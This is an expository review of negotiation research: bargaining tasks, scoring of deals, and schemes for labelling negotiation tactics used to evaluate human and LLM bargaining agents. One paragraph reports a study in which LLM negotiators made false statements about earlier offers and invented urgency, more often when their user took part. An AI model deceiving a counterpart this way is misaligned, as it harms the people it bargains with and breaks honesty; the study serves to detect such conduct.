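# Strategy labels for negotiation dialogue and their use in evaluating AI bargaining agents

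## Bargaining tasks and how their outcomes are scored

Negotiation is a dialogue in which parties with different interests look for an agreement that each prefers to no agreement. People negotiate over salaries, house prices, treaties and household chores, and software has begun to do some of this for them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart started using a system from the firm Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators could not have handled one by one. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, now bargain with people and with each other.

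Researchers who study bargaining usually give two parties a small task with fixed payoffs, let them talk until they agree or give up, and then score the deal. Many also classify what the parties said using strategy labels. A strategy label is a category that a person or machine assigns to a turn of the conversation based on its bargaining purpose, such as finding out what the other side wants, describing a need or appealing to fairness. Researchers use these labels to try to explain why a negotiator did well or badly, since the final score measures only how well they did.

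Negotiators can get similar scores while bargaining differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each player holding private values for most of the colours. They then had LLM agents play the same games from the same starting positions. In the three-colour version, the people captured 59% of the largest possible gain from trade, and agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, captured 62%. The people tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, while GPT-4o tended to offer more than it asked for. It did well because the other players, also GPT-4o, readily accepted, but the same habit could reduce its gains against a tougher counterpart. Players in this game could only exchange offers, and there are many more ways to reach the same score when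 the parties can also talk.

### Bargaining over a price

The simplest bargaining task has a single issue, usually a price. Suppose the seller of a bicycle won't take less than $200 and the buyer won't pay more than $260. These limits are their reservation values, the worst outcomes they would accept. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal, and negotiation researchers call that range the zone of possible agreement. A price of $215 leaves the buyer $45 better off and the seller $15 better off, while a price of $245 reverses those gains. Within the zone, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, so this is a distributive negotiation, in which the parties divide a fixed amount.

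Agreement rate alone can mislead, even when the parties bargain only over price. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 LLMs negotiate a price with a simulated counterpart whose reservation value the researchers knew and the models did not. When a deal was possible, nearly all the models almost always reached one, but the share of the zone they captured varied considerably. Among models that closed at least 97% of the possible deals, the average share ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, 99.9%, but the lowest share in this group. A third of the test cases had no zone because the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. The right move in those cases was to leave, and Zhang and colleagues counted any agreement as an error, so a high agreement rate is a good result only when a deal was possible.

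### Bargaining over several issues

In multi-issue bargaining the parties negotiate over several items or terms at once, so that they can trade one against another. A job offer has a salary, a start date and a location; a lease has a rent and a length. Researchers commonly describe what a deal is worth to a party with an additive formula, which *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) gives in its general form:

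u(deal) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ

Here e₁ is how good the deal is for that party on the first issue, w₁ is how much the party cares about that issue, and so on through all m issues. If two parties weight the issues differently, each can concede on an issue it cares little about in return for one it cares about more, so that both do better than they would with a plain compromise.

Searching for such trades is called integrative negotiation. The contrast with distributive negotiation comes from Walton and McKersie's classic work on labour relations, which *Increasing Integrative Negotiation in European Organizations Through Trustworthiness and Trust* summarises. Walton and McKersie treated the two as processes within the same negotiation rather than as separate kinds of negotiation, which is still the useful way to think of them. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that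 takes its scenarios from business-school courses, describes them as creating value (making the total larger) and claiming value (taking a larger part of it). Someone bargaining over a job offer normally does both.

The integrative potential of a negotiation is how much the parties can gain from trading across issues. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. A Pareto-optimal deal can still be very lopsided, and it need not have the highest possible combined score, as an example from the campsite task will show.

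Finding a good trade depends on knowing what the other side wants, but people tend to guess wrong at first. The fixed-pie bias is the assumption that the other side wants the same things you want, and just as much, so that any gain for them must be a loss for you. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, credit the idea partly to work by Bazerman and Neale in 1983. In two studies, Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators started with this assumption, and that those who saw the other side's interests accurately got better results. Most learning happened in the first few minutes, and people who learned early earned more than those who learned late. Thompson and Hastie also found that a substantial number of people failed to notice when both sides wanted the same outcome, and settled for something worse.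 This mistake was apparently unrelated to the fixed-pie bias.

According to Zhu and colleagues, negotiation requires strategic reasoning and theory of mind, which is the ability to infer what another party wants, believes and intends.

### The campsite task

Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *CaSiNo*, built a multi-issue task that researchers still use with the newest models. Two people play neighbours at a campsite. Everyone already has basic supplies, and the neighbours have to divide some extras: three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. Each person receives a private, random ranking of the three types. A package of the type that ranks highest is worth 5 points to that person, a package of the middle type 4, and a package of the lowest type 3. With h, m and l for the number of packages of each, a person's score is

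points = 5h + 4m + 3l

and someone who walked off with all nine packages would score 36.

Before talking, each player watches a short negotiation tutorial and writes down reasons for wanting the supplies in their assigned order of priority. One player wrote that they needed water to take a lot of medicine, and another that they had two teenage boys to feed. The players in each pair then exchange written messages for at least ten turns, and one enters a deal that the other can accept or reject. If either player walks away, both get 5 points, the value of one top-priority package.

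The camping scenario is meant to give players something to talk about. In an earlier task, Deal or No Deal, players divided books, hats and balls that had no meaning for them, and most of the conversations consisted mainly of swapping offers. Players in the camping task also chat, plead, explain and object, while the payoffs stay simple enough to score. Chawla and colleagues collected 1,030 of these conversations from 846 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and later annotated part of the collection with nine strategy labels. Players received $2 for taking part and 8.33 cents for each point, which added at most $3.

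Walking away is rarely sensible here. Any two packages are worth at least 6 points, so a division that gives each camper two or more packages beats the 5 points for walking away, whatever the rankings. Of the 64 possible divisions (each type can go 0–3, 1–2, 2–1 or 3–0), 56 give each camper at least two packages. In the whole collection, a player walked away only 36 times.

### The largest joint total

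How many points can two campers earn between them? To get the largest total, each package should go to the person who values it more. The joint maximum is therefore three times the sum, over the three types, of the higher of the two values. It depends only on how the two rankings line up, and there are six possibilities. Take a first camper who values food at 5, water at 4 and firewood at 3:

| Second camper's values (food, water, firewood) | Sum of the higher values | Joint maximum |
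|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 36 |
| 4, 5, 3 | 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 | 39 |
| 5, 3, 4 | 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 | 39 |
| 4, 3, 5 | 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 | 42 |
| 3, 5, 4 | 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 | 42 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 | 42 |

When the two campers rank the items identically, the negotiation is purely distributive, since every division of the nine packages gives a combined score of 36. When they share a top or bottom priority but differ on the rest, the maximum combined score is 39. In the remaining three pairings, they share only their middle priority or none at all, and the maximum is 42. Chawla and colleagues call these low, medium and high integrative potential. With random rankings, about half of all pairs should fall in the high group.

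The table also shows how the fixed-pie bias can lower both campers' scores. Two campers with opposite rankings, as in the last row, might each assume that the other wants the same things and split every type evenly. If packages could be halved, this would give each camper 18 points. If each instead took all of their own favourite and they split only the water, each would get 21.

People find these trades to some extent. In the collection, joint points rose with integrative potential, with a correlation of 0.425. The increase must come from packages going to the person who wants them more, because pairs who divided the packages at random would average 36 joint points in all six pairings, however high the maximum.

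One conversation that Chawla and colleagues print in full shows how creating and claiming value get mixed up. The first camper ranked water highest, then food, then firewood. The second ranked food highest, then firewood, then water. They agreed that the first camper would get three water and one food, and the second would get two food and three firewood. The first scored 19 points and the second 22, for a total of 41 out of a possible 42. Giving the first camper's package of food to the second would have added the missing point, since it was worth 4 points to the first and 5 to the second, but the first camper would have lost four points. The second camper had suggested trading all the water for all the food, and the first refused, saying food was essential to the group's morale. The deal they reached is still Pareto-optimal, because no other division gives either of them more without giving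 the other less.

### Measures of outcome

A researcher can score a deal like this in several ways. Own points measure how well one negotiator did, and joint points measure how well the two did together. Zhu and colleagues first subtract what each side would have got by walking away. In the example, that leaves 14 and 17 points, or 31 of a possible 32, so the campers created 97% of the available value and divided it 45 to 55. Zhu and colleagues scored 23 pairs of business students the same way in a different, more complicated exercise about a job offer, and the pairs averaged 87%.

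Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) made the joint total the target in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Some of their tests adapt the campsite task and Deal or No Deal, with a scripted teammate who presses for its own split and threatens to leave. A model earns full marks for reaching the best joint deal, half marks for holding firm without reaching it and nothing for giving in. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the best deal in only 14% of these conflicts. Wu and colleagues scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain the failures.

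An agent can have a higher agreement rate, the proportion of negotiations that end in a deal, but earn fewer points per deal. In a competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, 253 people wrote instructions for LLM agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In negotiations with several issues, they also earned more points on average when failed negotiations were included, but fewer when only deals were counted.

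Some studies also measure how the parties felt about the negotiation. Chawla and colleagues asked each camper to rate, on five-point scales, their satisfaction with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent. Satisfaction correlated much more strongly with liking for the opponent (0.702) than with points (0.376). Some people scored badly but were content because they thought the other side had made the better case. "My partner had better reasons for needing the firewood," one of them wrote. Other studies use a longer questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory of 2006. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes it as covering the terms of the deal, the negotiator's sense of their own competence, the fairness of the process and the relationship with the counterpart. These ratings matter most when the two parties will have to deal with each other again.

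Payoffs can also fail to reveal misconduct. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including the campsite task. Their version of that task gives 0 points rather than 5 for a failed negotiation, so the scores are not directly comparable with the human ones. Another LLM read the transcripts for misconduct, such as false statements about earlier offers and invented urgency. Misconduct towards the counterpart roughly doubled when the agent's user, also played by an LLM, took part in the process. Misconduct did not correlate with the payouts, so it could be detected only by reading the conversations.

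## Schemes for classifying what negotiators say

To count what negotiators say, researchers need a scheme (also called a taxonomy), a set of labels with definitions and rules for applying them. Srnka and Koeszegi (2007) describe the work in stages: cutting the transcripts into units, settling on categories, and assigning the units to categories. Two coders can disagree about where one unit ends and the next begins, or about which label a unit should get, so researchers check the two kinds of agreement separately. They use a statistic called Guetzkow's U for the unit boundaries and, often, Cohen's kappa for the labels.

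Before coding starts, the designer of a scheme decides what unit coders will label, which can be a clause, a sentence, a whole turn or an entire phase of the negotiation, and whether a unit may have more than one label. The labels can describe what a remark does in the conversation, such as asking a question, or what it does for the speaker's bargaining position. The categories can come from a theory of negotiation or from reading transcripts, and most designers use both.

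### Coding human negotiations

Much of the theory comes from Walton and McKersie's 1965 book on labour negotiations. Besides distributive and integrative bargaining, they described attitudinal structuring, in which negotiators try to shape how the two sides feel about each other, and intraorganizational bargaining, in which a negotiator persuades their own side to accept a deal. Walton and McKersie worked from case histories and did not count utterances, but later schemes still reflect their categories. For instance, labels for small talk, compliments and apologies mostly cover attitudinal structuring.

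The counting methods came from research on small groups. Around 1950 the social psychologist Robert Bales devised Interaction Process Analysis, which sorts each contribution to a discussion into one of twelve categories. Six concern the task, such as asking for an opinion, and six concern feelings, such as showing tension. Bales's categories had no place for a threat or a withdrawn concession, which a student of arms talks would very much want to count. In the 1970s the political scientists Charles Walcott and Terrence Hopmann adapted the method to diplomacy and called the result Bargaining Process Analysis. Their scheme has labels for:

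- substantive moves, such as making a proposal, accommodating the other side or retracting a concession
- strategic moves, meaning commitments, threats and promises
- questions, answers, agreement and disagreement
- expressions of feeling
- remarks about procedure

Hopmann and King used this kind of coding to study how delegations at the talks that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty responded to each other and to outside events.

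Researchers who study multi-issue bargaining needed finer labels for the information negotiators share. Weingart, Bennett and Brett (1993) used Towers Market, an exercise in which four shopkeepers plan a shared market, to test whether groups do better when they discuss several issues together or one at a time. A useful scheme for this question has to distinguish statements about which issues matter most to the speaker from arguments for a position, because negotiators need to know each other's priorities to make trades across issues. According to Dowie et al., the Towers Market scheme began as a tool for analysing decision-making, and Weingart, Olekalns and Smith validated it for negotiation in 2004.

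Totals leave out the order in which strategies occur. Two negotiations may each contain five threats, but in one every threat provokes another, while in the other the counterpart answers each with a question. Olekalns and Smith (2000) therefore studied how sequences of strategies in competitive negotiations related to the best outcomes. Adair and Brett's *The Negotiation Dance* compared sequences across stages of a negotiation and between cultures. An earlier article, *Interaction Analysis* (1983), applied Markov chain analysis, which estimates how likely each label is to follow the one before it.

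Sequences of moves carry a lot of information about how negotiators behave. Taylor and Donald (2003), in *Foundations and Evidence for an Interaction-Based Approach to Conflict Negotiation*, found that negotiators use only a small part of the range of possible responses, and that the range narrows as the sequence gets longer. Knowing a chain of four moves (cue, response, cue, response) reduced uncertainty about behaviour by over 70%, compared with about 10% for individual differences and less than 1% for context. The largest figure warrants some caution, because behaviour can look more predictable than it is when each chain has only a few examples. A scheme with 20 labels allows 160,000 chains of four, most of which will occur rarely or never in any collection of transcripts.

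Coding by hand takes trained people and a lot of time, so relatively few negotiation researchers did it. Some researchers used computers to measure simpler features, such as the number of first-person pronouns (taken as a sign of self-concern) or the emphasis in a speaker's voice. Language-processing researchers, who wanted to build bargaining programs as well as study people, later developed their own schemes.

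### Dialogue acts, tactics, strategies and intentions

These schemes classify dialogue acts, tactics, strategies and intentions, though researchers use these terms loosely. Suppose a camper asks a neighbour, "How much of that water do you really need?" The dialogue act, or conversational function, is a question. The tactic is the remark's purpose in the bargaining, which here is to find out the neighbour's priorities. The strategy is the broader approach the tactic belongs to, perhaps a search for trades that help both campers. The intention is what the speaker privately hopes to achieve, which may be less friendly than the tactic suggests. This camper might want to know how badly the neighbour needs water in order to demand more in return for it.

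A coder can usually identify the dialogue act from the words and a little context. Identifying the tactic takes more judgement, and the speaker's intention may be impossible to determine from the transcript. Most strategy labels name tactics, although many schemes include some dialogue acts. Making an offer, for example, is a dialogue act in one scheme and a tactic in another.

### Dialogue acts in Catan and on Craigslist

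In the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, players collect and trade resources such as wood, wheat and sheep. *Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue* (Asher, Hunter and colleagues, 2016) describes the STAC corpus, a collection of chat from an online version of the game, recorded to study conversation between people whose goals conflict. Annotators divided each turn into short units, usually clauses, and labeled each unit as an offer, counteroffer, acceptance, refusal or other. "Anybody have any sheep?" counts as an offer, although it is phrased as a question and doesn't specify how many sheep the player wants or what they would give in return. The annotators recorded the resource and left the other details blank.

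Some units are hard to classify because each can have only one label. A player who answers a request for ore by saying that she has wheat is turning down one trade and suggesting another. The scheme also has no separate label for reasons, so they fall under "other". In an example from Asher and colleagues, a player responds to a request for sheep with "Sorry", which is a refusal, and then adds "Need my sheep", which is "other". The campsite scheme, by contrast, has a label for describing a need. *Dialogue Act Classification in Group Chats with DAG-LSTMs* (2019) gives the totals for the corpus: 1,571 offers, 1,546 refusals, 658 acceptances, 643 counteroffers and 7,012 units of "other" (61%).

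The STAC corpus has a second layer of annotation that recovers some of what the labels leave out by linking units through relations such as question and answer, explanation or contrast. *Modelling Strategic Conversation* (Afantenos, Asher and colleagues, 2012) shows both layers in a pilot version of the scheme. The question "do you want to trade?" is an offer in the negotiation layer and a follow-up question in the second layer. The pilot also had a label for strategic comments, such as a third player's remark that "joel fancies a bit of your clay", but the final list of five labels omits it.

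Neither layer can establish what a player intends. In one exchange, a player with no ore asks for some, and another player, who has two, answers "nope sorry". This reply turns down the trade whether it means "I have none" or "none for you". Asher and colleagues, who could check the players' hidden resources, thought such replies were arguably lies, or at least misdirection.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, used dialogue acts to control a bargaining program. They collected 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over goods from real Craigslist listings. One part of their program turns each incoming message into an act, another chooses the act to reply with, and a third writes the reply. A developer can then change how hard the program bargains without changing how it talks.

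The program assigns acts using an ordered list of simple rules that look for prices and key phrases. It applies the first rule that matches, so every message gets exactly one act. The first price mentioned is a proposal, and a new price later is a counter. A message with no price but a phrase such as "too high" is labeled "vague-price". These labels leave out much of what sellers say to persuade buyers. In one conversation about an old television, the seller said that it "works like a champ", and the label was "inform" because the buyer had just asked about its condition. The seller later came down to $245 and offered free delivery if the buyer lived nearby. The label for that message was "counter(245)", which omits the delivery offer.

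He and colleagues meant the acts to be only an outline, and they list some of what the acts omit, including embellishment, side offers and appeals to sympathy. Their program restores some of this by reusing sentences from the human conversations that fit both the act and the preceding message. This works for generating replies, but researchers cannot use these labels to test whether appeals to sympathy are effective.

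### Tactics for sellers

Zhou, He and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, labelled the same kind of Craigslist conversation to build a program that watches a negotiation and suggests what the seller should do next. General advice such as "focus on interests, not positions" is hard to follow in the middle of a chat, so they turned principles from the negotiation literature into 15 concrete tactics. That principle, for instance, covers describing the product, embellishing it and addressing the buyer's concerns. Offering free delivery belongs under inventing options for mutual gain, and mentioning one's family under building trust. These are all integrative strategies. The three distributive tactics are showing dominance, expressing negative sentiment and using words of certainty. A message can have any number of tactics.

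Zhou and colleagues annotated 200 conversations and trained classifiers on them to detect some of the tactics. For others they used word lists, which are quick and consistent but sometimes crude. In their example of certainty words, a seller says an item "has always had a screen protector". The word "always" causes the remark to be labelled as insisting on one's position, although the seller seems to be describing a well-kept phone. The detector for side offers matches words such as "deliver" and "throw in", so it would presumably also flag a seller's refusal to deliver.

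One of the 15 tactics is to let the buyer name a price first. Sellers who do this may learn something about what the buyer is willing to pay. No single message contains the tactic, so the program has to keep track of who has mentioned a price. Many bargaining tactics consist partly of what a negotiator leaves unsaid, and a coder who reads one utterance at a time will miss them.

### Acts defined by the movement of the price

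Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023), in *Language of Bargaining*, had people negotiate the price of a house by voice. The listing price was $240,000, and the private valuations were $235,000 for the buyer and $225,000 for the seller. In a second version of the task, participants could only exchange written numbers. The average agreed price was almost the same in both versions, about $230,000, but the prices varied only about a third as much when people could talk. To study what the talk was doing, Heddaya and colleagues annotated the spoken negotiations with six "bargaining acts":

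- **New offer:** a price that nobody has mentioned before.
- **Repeat offer:** a price that is already on the table.
- **Push:** an attempt to bring the other side's price closer to one's own, such as saying that an offer is a little too low.
- **Comparison:** a reference to other houses or outside considerations.
- **Allowance:** a move towards the other side's latest offer.
- **End:** the acceptance that closes the deal.

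A turn can contain several acts. An allowance usually comes with a new offer, because a negotiator who gives ground normally names a new figure. Coders need the history of the negotiation to apply most of these labels, since the same figure can be a new offer or a repeat depending on what came before. The rule for repeats is very literal. One of the examples is a speaker checking that the other side still thinks $240,000 is too high, which mentions an old price without obviously offering it again.

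The scheme works well for tracking concessions, but it has no label for rapport or sympathy and puts most forms of pressure into the single category of push. A buyer who claims to have little money and a buyer who criticises the kitchen may both count as push, although a seller could react to them differently.

### The Diplomacy tactics

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. The players negotiate in private messages and then all submit secret orders to their armies and fleets, so they can break their promises. In *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023) studied whether players' negotiating behavior predicts whether others trust them and whether they win.

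Jaidka and colleagues began with existing schemes for persuasion, which draw on three modes of rhetoric that go back to Aristotle: ethos (credibility), logos (reasoning) and pathos (emotion). In trial annotations, the existing categories mostly covered pathos, but Diplomacy players also spent a lot of time discussing plans and guessing what others would do. Jaidka and colleagues therefore extended the ethos and logos groups. The resulting scheme has three ethos labels, for the speaker's move, the recipient's move and another player's move, along with one logos label (reasoning) and one pathos label (friendliness). The speaker's and recipient's moves originally shared a label, which they split after a first round of annotation, when they also simplified the instructions.

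*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme into a list of eight tactics. It merges the speaker's and recipient's moves again and divides friendliness into five. The examples below are invented.

| Group | Tactic | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | Game move | The sender's or receiver's own moves | "I'll hold Munich if you stay out of Burgundy." |
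| Ethos | Share information | News about other players | "Russia says she's heading for Sweden." |
| Logos | Reasoning | Justifying, predicting or looking back on moves | "Then he can't defend Belgium." |
| Pathos | Rapport | Building trust and mutual understanding | "You and I make a good team." |
| Pathos | Apologies | Regret about past moves | "Sorry about Trieste." |
| Pathos | Personal thoughts | The sender's opinions or feelings | "This turn makes me nervous." |
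| Pathos | Compliment | Praise for the receiver or their moves | "That was a clever retreat." |
| Pathos | Reassurance | Support about the receiver's position | "Your southern border is safe." |

Annotators answer a yes-or-no question for each tactic, and a message can get more than one yes. The question about game moves covers suggestions, acceptances, questions and clarifications, so it combines nearly all the categories that the Catan scheme separates. A yes roughly identifies a message's topic without specifying its purpose. The question about compliments also covers greetings, so "hello" can count as a compliment, although the definition mentions only positive messages about the receiver.

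The grouping is also debatable. Jaidka and colleagues put talk about moves under ethos because disclosing plans and information can build a player's credibility. This makes sense when players reveal their own plans, but less so when they tell an ally where to send an army. The eight tactics can be useful descriptions even if it is wrong to group the first two under credibility, the third under reasoning and the other five under emotion.

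### One exchange under three schemes

Suppose that someone advertises a used bicycle for $270. A buyer writes, "Could you do $210? It's for my daughter, and the shop in town has a newer one for less." The seller answers, "I can't sell it for that, but I could drop to $240 and throw in the lock." Three of the schemes were made for haggling over a price and fit this invented exchange without adjustment. The main labels would be roughly these:

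| Scheme | Buyer's message | Seller's reply |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Propose (210) | Counter (240) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Propose a price, use hedges, build rapport | Propose a price, use hedges, negotiate side offers |
| Heddaya and colleagues | New offer, push, comparison | New offer, push, allowance |

The first row keeps only the two prices, which is enough for a program that has to choose its next price. The scheme of Zhou and colleagues labels the lock as a side offer. It counts the mention of the daughter as rapport because its word list includes family members, although the buyer probably mentions her to get a lower price. It does not record the rival shop because it has no tactic for pointing to an alternative.

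Using the bargaining acts, a coder would label the shop as a comparison. The seller's drop in price would be an allowance if the coder treats the advertised price as an earlier offer. But these labels leave out the daughter and the lock. The lock is part of what the buyer would get for $240, so a researcher who tracks only the price would overstate how much the seller is asking for the bicycle itself. The labels under all three schemes would be the same even if the buyer had invented the shop.

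### Why counts from different schemes cannot be pooled

The schemes differ in nearly every respect that affects a count:

| Scheme | Task | Unit | Labels per unit | What the labels mostly record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues | Catan trades | Clause | One of 5 | What happens to an offer |
| He and colleagues | Craigslist prices | Message | One of about 10 | The next step in the haggling |
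| Zhou and colleagues | Craigslist prices | Message | Any of 15 | Selling tactics and wording |
| Heddaya and colleagues | House prices, spoken | Turn | Any of 6 | How the price moves |
| Jaidka and colleagues | Diplomacy | Sentence | Any of 5 | Topic and tone |
| Li and colleagues | Diplomacy | Message | Any of 8 | Topic and several kinds of tone |
| Chawla and colleagues | Campsite supplies | Utterance | Any of 9 | Prosocial or proself purpose |

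The choice of unit can change a result considerably. If a three-sentence message includes one apologetic sentence, the rate of apology is 100% by message and 33% by sentence. A negotiator who writes long messages will therefore seem to use more tactics per message than one who spreads the same words over several short ones. The number of labels allowed per unit also matters. In the Catan scheme, shares add up to 100%, so a larger share of offers means a smaller share of something else. In the Diplomacy data of Jaidka and colleagues, the shares for different labels can rise together. Of the sentences they used for the reasoning label, 79% contained reasoning, and of those they used for the friendliness label, 65% were friendly.

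Labels with similar names can also cover different things. If the two sides in a negotiation mention five different prices, Heddaya and colleagues would count five new offers, while the rules of He and colleagues would give one proposal and four counters. Under the Catan rules, a question like "Would you take less?" might well be another offer. In one scheme, "rapport" means personal disclosure, detected partly by words for friends and family, and in another it means "you and me" talk.

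Other differences come from the data. Jaidka and colleagues' rates cover only sentences of at least five words that the sender had marked as truthful. The five-word minimum removes many uses of "thanks" and "sorry". The task also limits what people can talk about. People in a seven-player game often share information about other players, but two campers negotiating with each other have no other players to discuss.

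Even closely related schemes can be hard to compare. The five pathos tactics of Li and colleagues come from the single friendliness label of Jaidka and colleagues, but adding up the five counts would not give the number of friendly messages, because a message that contains both an apology and a compliment would count twice. A researcher with the original annotations can instead count the messages that have at least one of the five labels, but would still have to convert sentences and messages to a common unit.

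The safest way to compare two sets of negotiations is to label both with the same scheme. To compare two schemes, a researcher can apply both to the same transcript, as the 1983 article *Interaction Analysis* did, and see where the labels coincide. Published totals are not enough for this, because they do not show which utterances received which labels.

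## The nine labels of the campsite corpus

Chawla and colleagues designed their scheme after collecting the campsite conversations, drawing on the negotiation literature and their own reading of the transcripts. An average conversation in the corpus, CaSiNo, has about 12 messages of some 22 words each. The corpus records how people bargain shortly after some coaching, because players first watched a tutorial that used two art collectors to illustrate four practices: open with a high offer, discuss preferences, express emotion appropriately, and use personal requirements to argue for what you want.

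Chawla and colleagues annotated 396 of the 1,030 conversations, a total of 4,615 utterances. They labelled whole utterances because a strategy could span several sentences and a single sentence could contain several strategies. According to the corpus's Hugging Face page, *Campsite Negotiation Dialogues*, the annotators were the CaSiNo paper's first three authors. They settled the guidelines by working through five conversations, and their understanding of the labels probably went beyond the short published definitions.

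### The grid behind the labels

One of the scheme's two distinctions is between prosocial strategies, which serve the interests of both sides, and proself strategies, which mainly serve the speaker's own. Psychologists also use these words for people, and a personality questionnaire classed 463 of the players as prosocial and 364 as proself, with 19 unclassified. The strategy labels describe utterances, so a proself person can make a prosocial remark.

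The other distinction is between generic strategies and those about preferences for particular items. Chawla and colleagues included it because of the fixed-pie bias, which negotiators are unlikely to overcome unless somebody brings up preferences.

| Group | Label | Example from the corpus | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial, generic | Small talk | "Hello, how are you today?" | 1,054 |
| Prosocial, generic | Empathy | "Oh I wouldn't want for you to freeze" | 254 |
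| Prosocial, generic | Coordination | "Let's try to make a deal that benefits us both!" | 579 |
| Prosocial, preferences | No-need | "We have plenty of water to spare." | 196 |
| Prosocial, preferences | Elicit-preference | "What supplies do you prefer to take the most of?" | 377 |
| Proself, generic | Undervalue-partner | "Do you have help carrying all that extra firewood?" | 131 |
| Proself, generic | Vouch-fairness | "That would leave me with no water." | 439 |
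| Proself, preferences | Self-need | A camper who feels the cold "would badly need to have more firewood" | 964 |
| Proself, preferences | Other-need | "we got kids on this trip, they need food too." | 409 |
| None | Non-strategic | "Hello, I need supplies for the trip!" | 1,455 |

Small talk covers any topic apart from the negotiation and usually comes at the beginning or end. Empathy means responding kindly to the other camper's personal circumstances, such as a medical emergency. Coordination can be explicit, as when a camper offers a trade or a mutual concession, or implicit, as when one suggests working together towards a deal. A camper uses no-need by giving a personal reason they can do without an item, which leaves more of it for the other side. Elicit-preference is an attempt to find out how the other side ranks the items.

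Among the proself labels, undervalue-partner means playing down what the other camper needs, for example by mentioning the basic supplies they already have or a shop near the campsite. Vouch-fairness is an appeal to fairness for the speaker's own benefit, including both complaints about a bad offer and approval of a good one. Self-need is an argument from the speaker's own circumstances, such as needing water because they sweat a lot.

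Other-need is the same kind of argument made for somebody else, such as children who have to keep warm. Chawla and colleagues class it as proself even though the speaker is asking on behalf of others, citing research that associates negotiating for others with more demanding and inflexible bargaining.

Annotators used the label non-strategic when they saw none of the nine strategies, which happened in 32% of utterances. The other 3,160 utterances have 4,403 labels, or about 1.4 each. Small talk and self-need account for nearly half of those labels. No-need, which gives the other side some of the most useful information for a trade, occurs only about once in every two conversations.

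Overall, 56% of the strategy labels are prosocial, but the share falls to 42% without small talk. A researcher who uses the overall share to measure how cooperative a negotiator is would partly be measuring how much small talk the negotiator makes.

### From strategies to intentions

Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NegotiationToM*, turned the annotated conversations into a test of theory of mind for LLMs. They followed the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of action in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A camper's desire is their own ranking of the items, as far as the conversation has revealed it, and their belief is what they think the other camper's ranking is. Five graduate students annotated desires and beliefs after each round of conversation. For intentions, Chan and colleagues converted the existing strategy labels:

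| Strategy label in CaSiNo | Intention in NegotiationToM |
|---|---|
| Small talk | Build rapport |
| Empathy | Show empathy |
| Coordination | Promote coordination |
| No-need | No need |
| Elicit-preference | Discover preference |
| Undervalue-partner | Undermine requirements |
| Vouch-fairness | Call out fairness |
| Self-need and other-need | Describe need |
| Non-strategic | No intention |

The self-need and other-need labels are merged because both describe a need for an item. This is reasonable for studying what speakers are trying to say, but it removes a distinction that matters for studying results, since other-need was associated with lower scores in the campsite data and self-need was not.

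Some of the new names also change the meaning. "Call out fairness" leaves out the condition that the appeal must benefit the speaker. "No intention", which Chan and colleagues define as no clear intention, is a strange label for a message that accepts a deal. The annotators had judged only that such messages contained none of the nine strategies.

The larger difficulty is that the original labels identify a speaker's tactic but not the intention behind it. A question about the neighbour's favourite item counts as "discover preference" whether the camper wants to help both sides or to drive a harder bargain. A model can therefore choose the correct label, which is useful, without identifying the motive.

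The wording of the test may also put models at a disadvantage. For the intention questions, Chan and colleagues gave the models a list of short descriptions, such as an intent "to promote coordination with the opponent". That phrase doesn't indicate that it covers explicit trade offers. In a separate test using the original strategy labels, they supplied definitions, but their definition of coordination leaves out the part about trades and concessions.

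### A labelled negotiation

Chawla and colleagues illustrate the labels with the conversation scored earlier, which ended with 19 points for one camper and 22 for the other. The first camper wanted water most and firewood least, the second wanted food most and water least, and neither could see the other's ranking.

The first camper asks how the second is doing and whether they have any preferences. This message is labeled small talk, coordination and elicit-preference. The second camper returns the greeting, asks for some firewood "to start off with" because their group likes bigger fires, and asks what the first would like. This message is labeled small talk, self-need, other-need and elicit-preference. It probably has both need labels because the camper says "we". The first camper is glad to hear about the fires, since their own group doesn't care much for them, and would rather have extra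 water. This reply is labeled small talk, empathy and no-need.

The bargaining starts when the second camper says that water is "a little important to us too" and suggests splitting it or taking more food instead. The annotators labelled this message coordination. The first camper asks what the second has in mind, and the second offers all the water in return for all the food. The annotators labelled both messages non-strategic. The first camper turns the offer down, saying that food is essential to the group's morale, and asks for one package of it. This message is labelled self-need and other-need.

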